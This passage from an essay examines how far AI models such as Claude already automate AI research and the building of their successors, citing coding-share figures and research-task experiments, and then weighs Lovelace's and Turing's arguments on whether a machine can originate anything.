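If half the work goes twelve times as fast, the whole goes only 1.85 times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this problem, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. OpenAI attributes its own acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term research and computing power, and only in smaller part to automation. So the evidence of company acceleration is good for Anthropic and weaker for OpenAI.

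The evidence for successor-building is more mixed. By May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and each engineer was adding eight times as much code as in 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, notes that research output hasn't grown eightfold, since coding is only part of the job, but estimates that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. Writing code to someone else's plan is also different from making the plan. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude takes part in over 90% of its AI research and development and leads 26% of it.

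Jaffe and Sherburn tested the planning separately. On eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data, each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments on a single chip for up to forty hours. They compared the models with the best attempt at each task by 24 human experts working under the same conditions. Opus 5.5 was about 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as those attempts, though the interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Here too, how quickly the models are getting "better" depends on the measure. Since December 2025 their efficiency has doubled about every three months, but the quality of their final results has kept doubling only about every fifteen.

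The models also had a score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. They didn't test whether models can choose which problems are worth working on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and other researchers agreed an estimated 77% of the time.

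Anthropic has also given Claude agents an open research problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two people spent a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents, which designed all their own experiments, closed 97%. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. An Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) says METR similarly concludes that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. So Claude currently builds much of its successor, but not alone. None of these results involves a model changing its own weights or instructions, so they aren't evidence of self-editing.

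### Whether a machine can originate anything

Some people would say that a machine can never do this by itself, however much of the work it takes over. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She said it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what we know how to order it to do.

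Turing's best-known reply is that machines often surprised him. This is weaker than it sounds, because dice can surprise you too, and he admitted that his surprises often came from careless calculation. But he used them to make the better point that people can know a fact without seeing all its consequences at once, though we tend to assume otherwise. In mathematics, for example, you can know the axioms and still have to work to find out what follows from them. A machine that works out consequences can therefore add something.

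His other reply, about learning, was to suggest building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it with something like rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it. He saw that this might look paradoxical, because a machine's rules are supposed to settle everything it will ever do and so shouldn't change. He answered that only the less basic rules change, and compared the fixed ones to the US Constitution. In a language model, the training algorithm stays the same while the weights change. Lovelace's description no longer fits, because although developers know how to order a computer to train a model, nobody knew how to order the model to disprove Erdős's conjecture.

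A critic can say that the model only developed what people had put into it. Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work wasn't the growth of a seed that teaching had planted in them. If originating something means producing it without outside causes, no person has ever done it. People do sometimes originate things in the sense of producing something valuable that nobody had put in or foreseen, and OpenAI's model did too.

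Jaffe and Sherburn applied a stricter standard than that. They checked 540 of the models' final submissions for any structural component that was new to the research literature, and found none. The human experts' submissions didn't contain one either, so the result is not good evidence for Lovelace's view. Most submissions from the experts and from the models' more efficient runs combined known methods in new ways, while the models' less efficient runs mostly followed existing recipes. People do sometimes invent new components, as they did for the transformer, but forty hours on one chip may not be a good opportunity to do so.

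Whether progress can continue without new ideas matters more. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress on their tasks may slow if it starts to require new ideas. The gains might then shrink, as in the right-hand column of the table of gains, until somebody had a new idea.

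Turing expected critics to say that when a machine surprises us, the surprise comes from our own creative act and not from the machine. He thought this led back to Jefferson's demand that a machine feel emotions, and added that we need the same creative act to be surprised by a person or a book. Anyone who thinks that originating something requires consciousness will say that only a conscious system could improve itself unaided. But METR's figures would be the same if Claude had no mind, and so would the results of a better training method that it found. Even an agent that rewrites its notes needs only a way to tell which notes lead to fewer failures. It would need a mind to want to be better, or to care whether the improved version is still itself.
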